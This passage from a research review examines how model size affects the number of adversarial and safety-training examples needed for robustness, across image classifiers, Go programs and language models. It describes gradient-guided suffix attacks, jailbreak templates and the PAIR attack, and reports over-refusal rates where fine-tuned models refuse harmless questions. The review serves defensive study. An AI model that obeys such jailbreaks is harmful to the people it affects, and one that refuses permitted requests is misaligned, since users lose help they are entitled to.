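Moving from the large to the huge network gained 0.2 points with 1.3 million distinct images and 2.2 points with 13 million. Under the additive law for CIFAR-10, the gain from a larger network does not depend on the amount of data, but the CIFAR-10 networks trained on almost every image just once, while these networks trained on each of the 1.3 million images more than 200 times. Robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues observed on ImageNet, may explain why the huge network gained so little with the smaller dataset. The comparison is also not perfectly controlled, because the huge network trained against slightly stronger attacks and, with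 13 million images, on smaller images.

Here, more data improved robustness more than a larger network did. The large network trained on 13 million distinct images was more robust than the huge one trained on 1.3 million, and took less than a third of the computation. Both processed the same total number of images, so the advantage came from variety rather than longer training.

The largest network, with a billion parameters, used about 12 times as much computation as the best earlier model and reached 71.0% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 59.6%. Its robustness also extended to types of attack not covered in its training. Against changes limited by their total Euclidean distance, it reached 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model trained on per-pixel attacks.

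All these figures measure final robustness. Wang, Li and colleagues did not train each network on several dataset sizes, so the figures don't show how many images the billion-parameter network needed to match a smaller one.

Robust models also remain less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares RobustBench models with ordinary ones and finds that the robust ImageNet models classify 50% to 84% of unaltered images correctly, while an ordinary reference model classifies 93.6% correctly.

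### Thirty-six models without adversarial training

Most image models get no adversarial training, and their developers may hope that scale alone makes them robust. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet photographs in six ways, including random colour changes, overlaid geometric patterns, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings of the same objects. Attack success rates fell by 13.4 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points with each tenfold increase in training images.

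These are correlations across models that also differ in other ways, such as architecture, training objective and how carefully the images were selected. Larger models also tend to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so part of the apparent effect of each may be due to the other. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of a tenfold increase was 12.5 points for parameters and 0.5 points for images.

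The amount of extra data needed to match the benefit of a larger model is therefore very uncertain. The separate fits imply that matching a tenfold increase in model size would take about 17,000 times as many images, while the joint fit implies about $10^{27}$ times as many. The joint estimate is so large because these models provide almost no evidence that more data helps once size is taken into account.

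The quality of the data may explain some of this. The most robust model, the largest in the DINOv2 family, trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web were almost as robust. Within the DINOv2 family, the larger models were more robust. This is the cleanest evidence on size, because all four models, which range from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters, trained on the same images.

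Zimmerli and colleagues chose the alterations in this study without reference to the model under attack, so the results do not cover the worst case. A model can handle nearly all of these alterations and still fail when an attacker deliberately searches for ones that fool it. Zimmerli and colleagues did not test whether the trends hold for attacks that use a model's gradients, and leave that to future work.

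The study's one small experiment on training with altered images used three copies of a standard 26-million-parameter network, trained on ImageNet photographs, half of which were covered by geometric patterns. The trained networks could handle new shapes and rotations of the pattern but not new colours. A developer facing this problem would need examples in different colours, and more examples in the old colours would probably not replace them. Since all three copies were the same size, the experiment does not show whether a larger network would have generalized further.

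### Models that combine images and text

CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and many systems that answer questions about pictures use its image network as their first stage. An attack on the image can therefore affect every later stage. One defence is to fine-tune CLIP on attacked images. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues trained the image network to give an attacked image nearly the same representation that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one. This training needs no labels, and systems built on CLIP can use the new network without further training.

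*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead used attacked images throughout CLIP's pretraining on web data, and again when teaching a larger model to follow instructions about images. The resulting version of CLIP was about 20 percentage points more robust on ImageNet than the best earlier ones. More adversarial data and computation gave a more robust model than light fine-tuning did. But this compares the final robustness of two training methods, so it does not show that a larger model needs fewer attacked images.

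Extra computation can also be used when a model answers a question, rather than during training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which mostly tests small image-text models, found that this can improve answers about unaltered images without improving answers about attacked ones. It helped much more when the model had already learned in training to follow security instructions on attacked images, at least partly. This result also concerns robustness after training, not the number of examples.

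### Speech and Go

Training on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the web taught OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper to cope well with background noise and unfamiliar recordings. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There Is More than One Kind of Robustness*, found that this robustness does not extend to deliberate attacks. Adding noise 35 to 45 decibels quieter than the speech could make the transcript much worse, or even replace it with a sentence the attacker chose. The experiment involved no adversarial training, so it doesn't show how many attacked recordings Whisper would need to learn to resist these attacks, or whether a larger version would need fewer.

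Go programs have a different advantage, because they can generate as many training games as their developers can afford. The best ones play far better than any human, but researchers have trained adversaries that beat them, often by getting them to misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences on the program KataGo: training on hand-made positions with such groups, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer.

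Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the attacks used in training were not varied enough and that the defences generalized poorly from them. They tested whether new adversaries could still win, but did not compare how many adversarial games networks of different sizes needed, so KataGo's weakness is not evidence that larger networks save no data. It does show that a superhuman network with a plentiful supply of training games can still lose to a variation of an attack that those games leave out.

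## Do larger language models need fewer attacked examples?

On simple classification tasks, larger language models need fewer attacked examples than smaller ones to reach the same robustness. Howe and colleagues showed this by giving models of many sizes repeated rounds of adversarial training and testing them along the way. The larger models reached a given attack success rate in fewer rounds but used more computation. It is much less certain how many fewer examples they need, and the reduction seems to be smaller than the one larger models show in ordinary fine-tuning.

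### The experiment

Howe and colleagues turned each language model into a classifier by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels. The resulting Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. Each first trained on 20,000 unaltered examples of one of six tasks:

- deciding whether an email is spam
- deciding whether a film review is positive
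- choosing the more helpful of two conversations with an AI assistant
- choosing the more harmless of two such conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- choosing the longer of two words

The team also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on the spam and harmlessness tasks. Most of the tasks are easy without an adversary. The smallest Pythia classifier got at least 98% of unaltered emails right, and the largest at least 99%. On film reviews, the figures were 86% and 96%. The attack success rate does not count these mistakes on unaltered text.

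Each attack searches automatically for a short piece of text that changes the classifier's answer when added to the input. The simplest attack tries random text. The strongest uses the model's gradients to guide the search, which requires full access to the model. A third requires only the model's outputs. The results below are from the gradient-guided attack unless otherwise noted.

In each round of adversarial training, the search attacks 200 training examples and adds them to a growing pool. The model then trains on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered. The number from the pool is 200 in the first round and 800 from the fourth round on, with preference given to recent examples and ones the model still gets wrong. After $r$ rounds, a model has trained on at most $200r$ different attacked examples. The search always targets the model in training, so large and small models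 learn from different attacked examples even when the number is the same.

### Size alone is not a reliable defence

Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models were more robust on average, but the effect varied by task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the word-length task, size made no apparent difference. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat more robust on the harmlessness task but not on spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small Qwen2.5 models had gained some robustness from pretraining on text written by larger models.

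Chance explains part of the variation. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) describe earlier experiments in which they fine-tuned the same Pythia model from several points in the last 3% of its pretraining. Versions that should have been almost identical differed widely in robustness. These differences, combined with random choices in fine-tuning, could outweigh the effect of doubling the model's size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold.

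Studies of models that write text similarly disagree about the effect of size. Howe and colleagues tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests and found that robustness rose steadily with size. The developer had already given these models safety training, which may explain why the trend was more consistent than for most of the classifiers. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested three of the same models, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the benefit of size depended on the type of attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models from five developers, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, and found that size did not predict robustness. The ranking of the models also changed with how the researchers measured a successful attack.

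Larger reward models can be more vulnerable to attack. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, so its weaknesses can pass into the model it trains. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested versions of one reward model with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. An attack that inserts sentences succeeded more often as size increased, although the 3-billion-parameter version was generally the most robust.

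All these comparisons use models as their developers released them or after ordinary fine-tuning, so they show how robust a model is before it trains on more attacked examples. Researchers have to do that training to find out how many examples the model needs.

### Fewer rounds, more computation

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training using at most 1,000 attacked examples cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image models tend to lose some accuracy when they are made robust.

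At every stage, larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to reach the same attack success rate. They still used more total computation, because the extra computation per round outweighed the savings from running fewer rounds.

A worked example in Howe and colleagues' appendix compares the computation needed to train a model with 44.7 million parameters for four rounds and one with 17.6 million for eight. The larger model trains on 800 attacked examples and the smaller one on 1,600. If each batch of training data counts as one update per parameter, the larger model needs about 9% more updates. This count leaves out the search for attacked examples, which also takes more computation per step on the larger model.

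Howe and colleagues (2024) say that larger models seem to have the greatest advantage when finding attacked examples is the bottleneck, as when human red-teamers have to write them. However, they found all their examples through automated searches, so their experiments do not test whether using a larger model saves as many human-written ones.

### How many examples does size save?

The later experiments show that larger models need fewer attacked examples, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many fewer. To keep computation roughly similar across sizes, Howe and colleagues gave smaller models more training rounds, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 60. They also lengthened the search during training, from about 8 steps to 64, because short searches soon stopped finding weaknesses. Each model went through this range on its own schedule. The last two columns below follow from the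 published schedule.

| Pythia model | Total rounds | Attacked examples in the pool at the end | Average search steps per example in the first five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 60 | 12,000 | 11 |
| 1 billion | 8 | 1,600 | 29 |
| 12 billion | 5 | 1,000 | 42 |

The researchers chose the totals, so the twelvefold difference between the first row and the last does not measure how much less a larger model needs. Comparing models after the same number of rounds has a different problem, because over the first five rounds the largest model trained on examples from searches almost four times as long as the smallest model's. If longer searches find more instructive examples, that explains some of the largest model's apparent efficiency. But larger Pythia models also take more search steps to fool, so using the same search for every size would have given the largest model attacks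 that were weak relative to its robustness.

The 2024 experiments, on Pythia models of up to about a billion parameters, avoid this problem because the search had the same length in every round. Each model began with 2,000 unaltered film reviews and received 200 attacked ones per round, and the researchers then tested it against a search three times as long as the one used in training. For the larger models, the attack success rate fell to 50% after three rounds and below 20% within ten. For the smaller models, it levelled off at around 50% after ten rounds. The larger models needed about 600 attacked examples to reach 50%, and the smaller ones perhaps 2,000. The comparison is rough because the smaller models' rate flattened out near 50%, so it is hard to tell when it reached that level. On spam, the gap between the two groups was smaller, and the smaller models' rate fell below 30% within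 ten rounds.

These results clearly support meaning (a) in the first section, a fall in the absolute number of attacked examples. They also fit (c), a head start without faster learning. Howe and colleagues report that large and small models benefited proportionally from adversarial training, and that large models that began with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

As a hypothetical example of such a head start, suppose that attacks initially succeed 90% of the time against a small model and 50% of the time against a large one. If the odds of a successful attack fall by the same factor in every round, a drop from 90% to 20% in five rounds means that the odds roughly halve each time.

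| Target attack success rate | Small model | Large model | Examples saved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 examples | about 390 | about 610 | 2.6 |
| 2% | about 1,700 | about 1,090 | about 610 | 1.6 |

The head start equals about 610 examples at either target, so it is a smaller share of the total when the target is stricter. In contrast, the scaling law for CIFAR-10 images implies a larger proportional saving at stricter targets. A developer who needs a very low attack success rate therefore can't assume that a saving measured at 50% will hold.

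After adversarial training, Qwen2.5 models of different sizes differed less in their resistance to a longer attack search than Pythia models did. This may be because the Qwen2.5 models covered a narrower range of sizes, 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters in this part of the study. It may also be because much richer pretraining had already given the small Qwen2.5 models what only the large Pythia models had. If so, adding parameters to a modern, heavily pretrained model would save fewer attacked examples than the Pythia results suggest.

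The evidence for (d), a lower floor, is mixed. In the 2024 experiments, models of different sizes seemed to level off at different attack success rates over 30 rounds, but Howe and colleagues caution that it would take many more rounds to establish that the smaller models cannot catch up. In the later experiments, adversarial training against the gradient-guided search also kept improving robustness to the attack that needs only the model's outputs, with no sign of a plateau at any size.

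### Does the robustness carry over to other attacks?

Developers rarely know in advance which attacks their models will face. If robustness to one attack doesn't carry over to another, they need new examples for the second. Howe and colleagues tested several combinations of training and test attack, and in all of them the training attack added text to the end of the input.

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result |
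|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | Longer version of the same search | Carried over at every size, at similar rates |
| Gradient-guided search | Weaker search that uses only outputs | Carried over at every size, with no advantage for larger models |
| Random text | Gradient-guided search | Helped small models more than large ones |
| Gradient-guided search | Same search, with text inserted 90% of the way through | Carried over better to larger models |
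| Gradient-guided search | Same search, with text at the start | Did not carry over reliably at any size |

Larger models had the clearest advantage when the added text moved from the end of the prompt to a point near the end. They kept most of their robustness, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. Task difficulty also mattered. Even the smallest models coped with the new position on the spam task, but the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did not on the much harder harmlessness task.

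Training examples with text added at the end of the prompt did not replace examples with text added at the start for any model tested, up to 12 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models can cope with attacks further from the ones they trained on, and this result shows only that 12 billion parameters were not enough for this change in position. It also comes from a single training run per model, because the attack took a lot of compute.

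The random-text result reversed between the two sets of experiments. In 2024, training on random text protected only the larger models against the gradient-guided search, and the researchers thought these models might have learned a general rule, such as ignoring a suspicious ending. In the later experiments, the attack success rate against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while the large models hardly benefited. Howe and colleagues now suspect that small models start out so vulnerable that a simple lesson about odd endings helps them, whereas large models need more sophisticated examples to improve. The amount of training may also have contributed, since the smallest model had up to 250 rounds with random text and the largest only five. The reversal is a reason to be cautious about claims that large models learn broader lessons from the same attacks.

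### Attackers and defenders

An attacker can respond to a more robust model by searching for longer. Attack success rose smoothly with the computation used for the search, both before and after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues therefore asked how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and how that amount grows as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training.

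At every model size studied, the computation the attacker needed grew more slowly than the defender's, roughly as $C^{s}$ with $s$ below 1, where $C$ is the defender's computation. With $s=0.5$, for example, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as much computation as before if the defender doubled theirs. The exponent was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

Given the same amount of computation for adversarial training, larger models took more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking sufficiently large models will eventually take more computation than defending them.

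Part of that shift would occur even if larger models learned nothing more from each example. Suppose that the number of search steps an attacker needs depends only on how many rounds of training the model has had, and grows as the number of rounds to the power $s$. Both sides pay in proportion to the number of parameters $N$ for every step. A defender with a fixed budget $C$ can then afford a number of rounds proportional to $C/N$, and the attacker's cost is proportional to

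$$N\left(\frac CN\right)^{s} = N^{1-s}\,C^{s}.$$

With $s=0.5$, a model ten times larger would take about three times as much compute to attack for the same defence budget, but only because each search step uses more compute. This helps the defender, but it is not evidence of better sample efficiency. The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the larger model and run it for ordinary users.

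The two figures also differ in scope, since the defender's is the total for adversarial training, which protects every input, and the attacker's is for a single input. Attacking thousands of inputs would take a lot of resources, but that may matter little to an attacker who needs only one success.

### Is the saving larger than in ordinary fine-tuning?

Pretrained models also need less ordinary fine-tuning data as they grow. If that requirement falls faster than the requirement for attacked examples, the ratio of robust to standard examples rises with scale, as it does for Large A in the invented table. Howe and colleagues gave every model the same 20,000 unaltered examples and did not measure the minimum each model needed, so their results do not show whether the ratio rises or falls.

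The best available benchmark comes from a different task. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) pretrained language models on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on Python code. They then worked out the effective data transferred, $D_T$, which is how much additional Python a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss without pretraining. For a model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining was worth about 1,000 times that many additional characters.

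When fine-tuning data are scarce, a simple formula fits the results:

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta},$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data and $N$ the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38. Doubling the fine-tuning data therefore raises the transferred data by only 13%, while doubling the number of parameters raises it by 30%. To keep $D_T$ constant as the model grows, a developer can reduce the fine-tuning data in proportion to

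$$N^{-\beta/\alpha}\approx N^{-2.1}.$$

Hernandez and colleagues say that a tenfold increase in model size helps about as much as a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. The benefit depends on pretraining. With a small, fixed amount of Python data, models trained from scratch soon stopped improving as they grew, but pretrained models kept improving.

The exchange rate also depends heavily on the pretraining data. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, $\beta$ stayed at 0.38 but $\alpha$ fell to 0.096. By the same calculation, a tenfold increase in model size then has the same effect on transfer as about 9,000 times as much fine-tuning data. The figure is this large because additional fine-tuning data now add very little to the amount transferred, and it is not a forecast for any particular project.

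The reduction in attacked examples looks much smaller. In the 2024 film-review experiment, the larger models needed roughly 3.3 times fewer attacked examples than the smaller ones. If that figure compares the smallest and largest models, with 7.6 million and about a billion parameters, the requirement shrinks as $N^{-0.25}$. If it compares the models on either side of the split between the groups, with about 45 million and 124 million parameters, the requirement shrinks as $N^{-1.2}$. Both exponents are well below 2.1. Even with the higher one, the ratio of robust to standard examples would rise about eightfold for each tenfold increase in model size.

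So the robust saving does not appear to exceed the standard one, and this comparison gives no support for (b), a falling ratio. But it combines results from two quite different experiments. Hernandez and colleagues measured how well models predict the next token of Python, and say it is unclear whether their formula extends to supervised learning, where each example has a label. Howe and colleagues measured attacks on classifiers, at a single target and with only two visible groups of models. A proper test would use one task and vary the number of unaltered and attacked examples separately for each model size.

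Later work on transfer gives another reason to doubt that pretraining will remove the need for attacked examples. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) held model size fixed at 2.8 billion parameters and varied the amount of pretraining. Its formula for the loss after fine-tuning has the form

$$L = \big(A(p)+G\big)\,f^{-\beta}+E,$$

where $p$ is the number of pretraining tokens, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data and $\beta$ is a new exponent. $A(p)$ vanishes as pretraining grows, and $E$ is the loss that no amount of data can remove. The constant $G$, the transfer gap, measures what pretraining cannot teach about the new task. However long the pretraining, reaching a loss of $L$ still takes at least

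$$f_{\min} = \left(\frac{G}{L-E}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

of fine-tuning data. The study did not include attacked inputs. But strings that a search has tuned to fool one particular model are unlike almost anything in ordinary text, so the gap for them could well be large. The gap might be smaller for disguises written in fluent prose, which resemble the stories and conversations that models see in pretraining.

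## How many safety examples does fine-tuning need, and does model size change the number?

In published experiments, a few hundred to about a thousand safety examples were enough to make a language model refuse nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. In the best-known early result, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) reported that mixing a few hundred safety examples into ordinary instruction training made models much safer. Bianchi's team built its dataset of 2,483 examples by rewriting prompts from a red-teaming collection as instructions and having GPT-3.5 answer them safely. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bianchi's team also found that using more than 2,000 examples increased over-refusal.

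### The measured curves

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 50 to 1,000 of these safety examples, drawn at random. An automatic judge scored the model's replies to plainly worded harmful requests on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). The average score was 2.37 without safety examples, 0.95 with 250 and 0.57 with 1,000, so 250 examples produced almost four fifths of the improvement that 1,000 did.

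In the study by Li, Yu and colleagues, the gains level off later. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 600 to 1,800 safety examples and tested it on 2,000 other requests from the same dataset, TRIDENT-Edge. Unsafe replies fell from 2.75% to 1.00% with the first 1,000 examples and to 0.70% with all 1,800. The drop over the last 800 examples was only six replies out of 2,000, which could be due to chance.

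In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 256 to 2,048 of Bianchi and colleagues' examples. The usual safe reply in this data is a refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") followed by an explanation, and Kim and Kim also tested each part alone. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples on a 7-billion-parameter model and concluded that about 1,000 were enough.

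Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECOT*, trained an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. Their test, MSSBench, pairs each neutral question with one safe and one unsafe image, so the wording alone does not reveal which request is harmful.

| Study and model | Safety examples | Harmful test requests | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 100; 250; 500; 1,000 | SALAD-Bench, attacked | 38.7%; 14.4%; 8.7%; 7.1% | Rises |
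| Li, Yu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 600; 1,000; 1,800 | TRIDENT-Edge | 2.75%; 1.00%; 0.70% | 11.4%; 13.0%; 12.2% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama 3.1 8B, refusal and explanation | 256; 512; 1,024; 2,048 | AdvBench, ordinary | 2%; 1%; 0%; 0% | 61%; 63%; 64%; 65% |
| The same, refusal only | 256; 512; 1,024; 2,048 | AdvBench, ordinary | 3%; 0%; 1%; 1% | 52%; 68%; 76%; 84% |
| The same, explanation only | 256; 512; 1,024; 2,048 | AdvBench, ordinary | 2%; 2%; 3%; 2% | 29%; 25%; 29%; 30% |
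| Zhang, Loye and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 1,000 | AdvBench, ordinary; attacked | 4%; 12% | 6.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 100; 500; 1,000; 2,030 | MSSBench | 54%; 43%; 41%; 48% | 9%; 31%; 35%; 33% |

The rates are comparable only within a study, since each study used its own tests and judges. Kim and Kim's over-refusal rates are high partly because their judge counts any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, even if the answer is otherwise helpful.

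### Over-refusal, the price of more safety data

A dataset that contains only refusals trains a model to refuse but has no examples of when to answer. The clearest case in the table is the 8-billion-parameter model that Kim and Kim trained on bare refusals. Going from 256 to 2,048 examples lowered its compliance with harmful requests from 3% to 1%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 52% to 84%. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

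Kim and Kim trace much of the problem to the refusal phrase, which a model can learn to associate with individual words. In one experiment, they added refusal phrases only to the roughly 51 training replies to requests containing a chosen word, and left the other replies as explanations. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless questions containing it, such as where to shoot a good photo, fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance also fell on harmless questions about money, but hardly changed on those about drugs, killing and stealing.

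Training on explanations alone cut over-refusal by about half. One-sentence explanations, about as long as a bare refusal, worked just as well, so the length of the replies was not the reason. Explanations made the model slightly less safe when there were few examples. On MaliciousInstruct, a second list of harmful requests, the Llama model complied with 6% after 256 explanations, compared with 2% after 256 replies in the usual format. With 2,048 examples, the rates were 0% with explanations and 1% with the usual format. Developers who use explanations can therefore add more data with a smaller rise in over-refusal, though over-refusal on XSTest still rose by 7 to 11 percentage points in the other three models.

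Another remedy for over-refusal is to add harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. Li, Yu and colleagues' model, trained with 1,200 safety examples and no such look-alikes, gave unsafe replies to 0.85% of harmful requests and refused 12.0% of harmless ones. Adding 1,200 look-alikes cut refusals of harmless requests to 1.4% but raised unsafe replies to 1.10%.

That result depends on test questions that resemble the training data. Li, Yu and colleagues produced the training and test look-alikes in the same way: one language model rewrote simple questions until a safety classifier flagged them, and a second model confirmed that they were still harmless. They also trained the model on their final dataset, again with 1,200 examples of each kind, and tested it on five other over-refusal benchmarks. It refused between 11% and 52% of the harmless requests.

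Even a few look-alikes can greatly reduce over-refusal. Zhang, Loye and colleagues included 100 harmless XSTest questions with their 1,000 safety examples. Without them, over-refusal reached 54.7% in one version of the 7-billion-parameter model, while attacks succeeded 1% to 2% of the time on average. With them, over-refusal was 7% to 12%, and attacks succeeded 4% to 7% of the time. They measured over-refusal on different XSTest questions.

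*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger training set of 15,000 look-alikes. Each answer explains which reading of the request is safe, helps with that reading, and warns about the unsafe one. Fine-tuning on this set substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without making models less safe overall. The researchers also tested 29 models on a separate set of look-alikes. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with fewer than half, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88%. These test requests are unusually hard because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had refused.

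The image experiment shows that more safety data can make a model worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, not just more cautious. As Ma and colleagues increased the number of unsafe examples from 100 to 2,030, the share of MSSBench requests their model handled correctly, with safe and unsafe requests weighted equally, fell from 69% to 59%. This happened even though they added an equal number of ordinary examples each time and each refusal gave a short reason. When they trained the same model on refusals without reasons, it refused practically every MSSBench request, safe or not.

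### Ordinary requests and attacked ones

AdvBench and similar lists contain plainly worded harmful requests, so they measure standard error. Tests with disguised requests give a lower bound on robust error. The TRIDENT-Edge test falls in between because some of its requests use jailbreak tactics (ways of disguising a request to get past safety training), but the training examples use the same tactics.

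With few examples, the difference between the two errors is large. After training on 256 examples in the usual format, Kim and Kim's four models complied with 1% to 2% of AdvBench requests but 14% to 19% of WildJailbreak requests, whose disguises imitate tactics from real users' conversations. Kim and Kim did not repeat this test with more examples, so their results don't show how many would close the gap.

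Li, Yu and colleagues come closer to measuring how much extra data is needed. They trained two models on random samples of 2,400 examples from existing datasets and then on the full datasets, and tested them on ordinary and attacked versions of SALAD-Bench. The table shows the share of unsafe replies.

| Model and training data | Ordinary, 2,400 examples | Ordinary, full dataset | Attacked, 2,400 examples | Attacked, full dataset |
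|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildJailbreak (262,000) | 5.9% | 5.7% | 33.1% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 1.8% | 1.7% | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, WildJailbreak (262,000) | 3.4% | 5.4% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

The second and third rows show the pattern we would expect if resisting attacks needs more data. On ordinary requests, 2,400 examples did about as well as the full dataset, but on attacked requests the full dataset cut unsafe replies by more than half. The other two rows show no such benefit. On another benchmark, S-Eval, the unsafe rate was 1.6 to 4.7 times as high for attacked requests as for ordinary ones, and this held for every model and dataset, including the full datasets.

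These comparisons do not give a ratio of robust to standard examples. The Qwen model may have reached 2.3% on attacked requests long before the 19,000th example, and it may have needed far fewer than 2,400 to reach 1.8% on ordinary ones. Training also made two passes through each dataset, so training on the larger ones used more computation as well as more varied examples.

In Pham and colleagues' experiment, however, safety on attacked requests improved at least as quickly as safety on ordinary ones. The first 250 examples lowered the attack success rate on SALAD-Bench from about 58% to 14.4%, a fall of three quarters, while the harm score on ordinary requests fell by 60%. The training examples were not written as jailbreaks, so ordinary safety examples can evidently protect against some ready-made jailbreaks.

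Protection against attacks grew slowly after the first few hundred examples. Doubling the examples from 500 to 1,000 lowered the attack success rate from 8.7% to 7.1%. If every further doubling brought the same proportional reduction, reaching 2% would take about 80,000 examples. This is a rough extrapolation from two uncertain measurements, but it suggests that adding more examples of the same kind is an inefficient way to remove the remaining failures. Choosing better examples helped somewhat. The model did about as well with 150 clear refusals spread evenly across categories of harm as with 200 random examples.

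To make their safety examples, Zhang, Loye and colleagues combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and sampled 1,000 of the resulting prompts that had safe answers. Their conclusion that 1,000 examples suffice therefore applies to jailbreak prompts, which take more work to produce than plain harmful questions, although templates reduce that work. They then tested the models with PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites a request in response to the target's answers. PAIR had at most three attempts per question, so an attacker with more attempts would probably do better.

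The attack success rate depended heavily on the content of those 1,000 answers. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on unmodified safe answers from DeepSeek-R1, PAIR succeeded on 54% of questions. When they instructed DeepSeek-R1 to write answers that refused immediately, without considering ways to go along with the request's framing, PAIR succeeded on 12%. In many of the original answers, DeepSeek-R1 had refused to give the dangerous information but considered playing the role that the jailbreak assigned to it. Excluding those answers from a 250-example training set that already excluded the other risky patterns lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 21%, with the number of examples held constant.

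### What happens when only the model size changes?

Kim and Kim trained models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters on the same 256 safety examples. When the training combined refusals with explanations, every model complied with only 1% or 2% of AdvBench requests. If 256 examples are enough for both the smallest and the largest model, a difference in how many they need would appear only with fewer examples, which Kim and Kim did not test in this experiment. They also did not compare the model sizes on requests with jailbreak attacks.

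With explanations alone, the larger models did slightly better. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct fell from 10% to 3% between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, and from 6% to 2% between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Among the Qwen models it fell from 7% to 3% between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and stayed at 3% at 72 billion.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested attacked requests on models of different sizes. The table compares two models from one family, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The last two rows show models that other researchers trained from the same starting points. "Attacked" is the success rate of the PAIR attack on 50 harmful questions, so each question counts for two percentage points.

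| Safety training | Attacked, 7B | Attacked, 32B | Over-refusal, 7B | Over-refusal, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 64% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 unmodified DeepSeek-R1 answers | 54% | 50% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 answers with a prompt to consider risks | 32% | 14% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 answers with a prompt to refuse immediately | 12% | 8% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 answers with short reasoning | 16% | 4% | 12.0% | 2.7% |
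| 1,000 answers with a safety checklist | 0% | 4% | 10.7% | 6.0% |
| STAR-1 (1,000 examples) | 42% | 46% | 34.0% | 12.4% |
| RealSafe-R1 (15,000 examples) | 8% | 12% | 36.0% | 16.0% |

With safety training, the larger model resisted attacks better than the smaller one in four of the seven comparisons and worse in three. Most of the differences are only two questions out of 50. The larger model did better in both comparisons with large differences (32% against 14% and 16% against 4%). PAIR succeeded about equally often on the two models before safety training, so these gains probably come from what the larger model learned from the examples.

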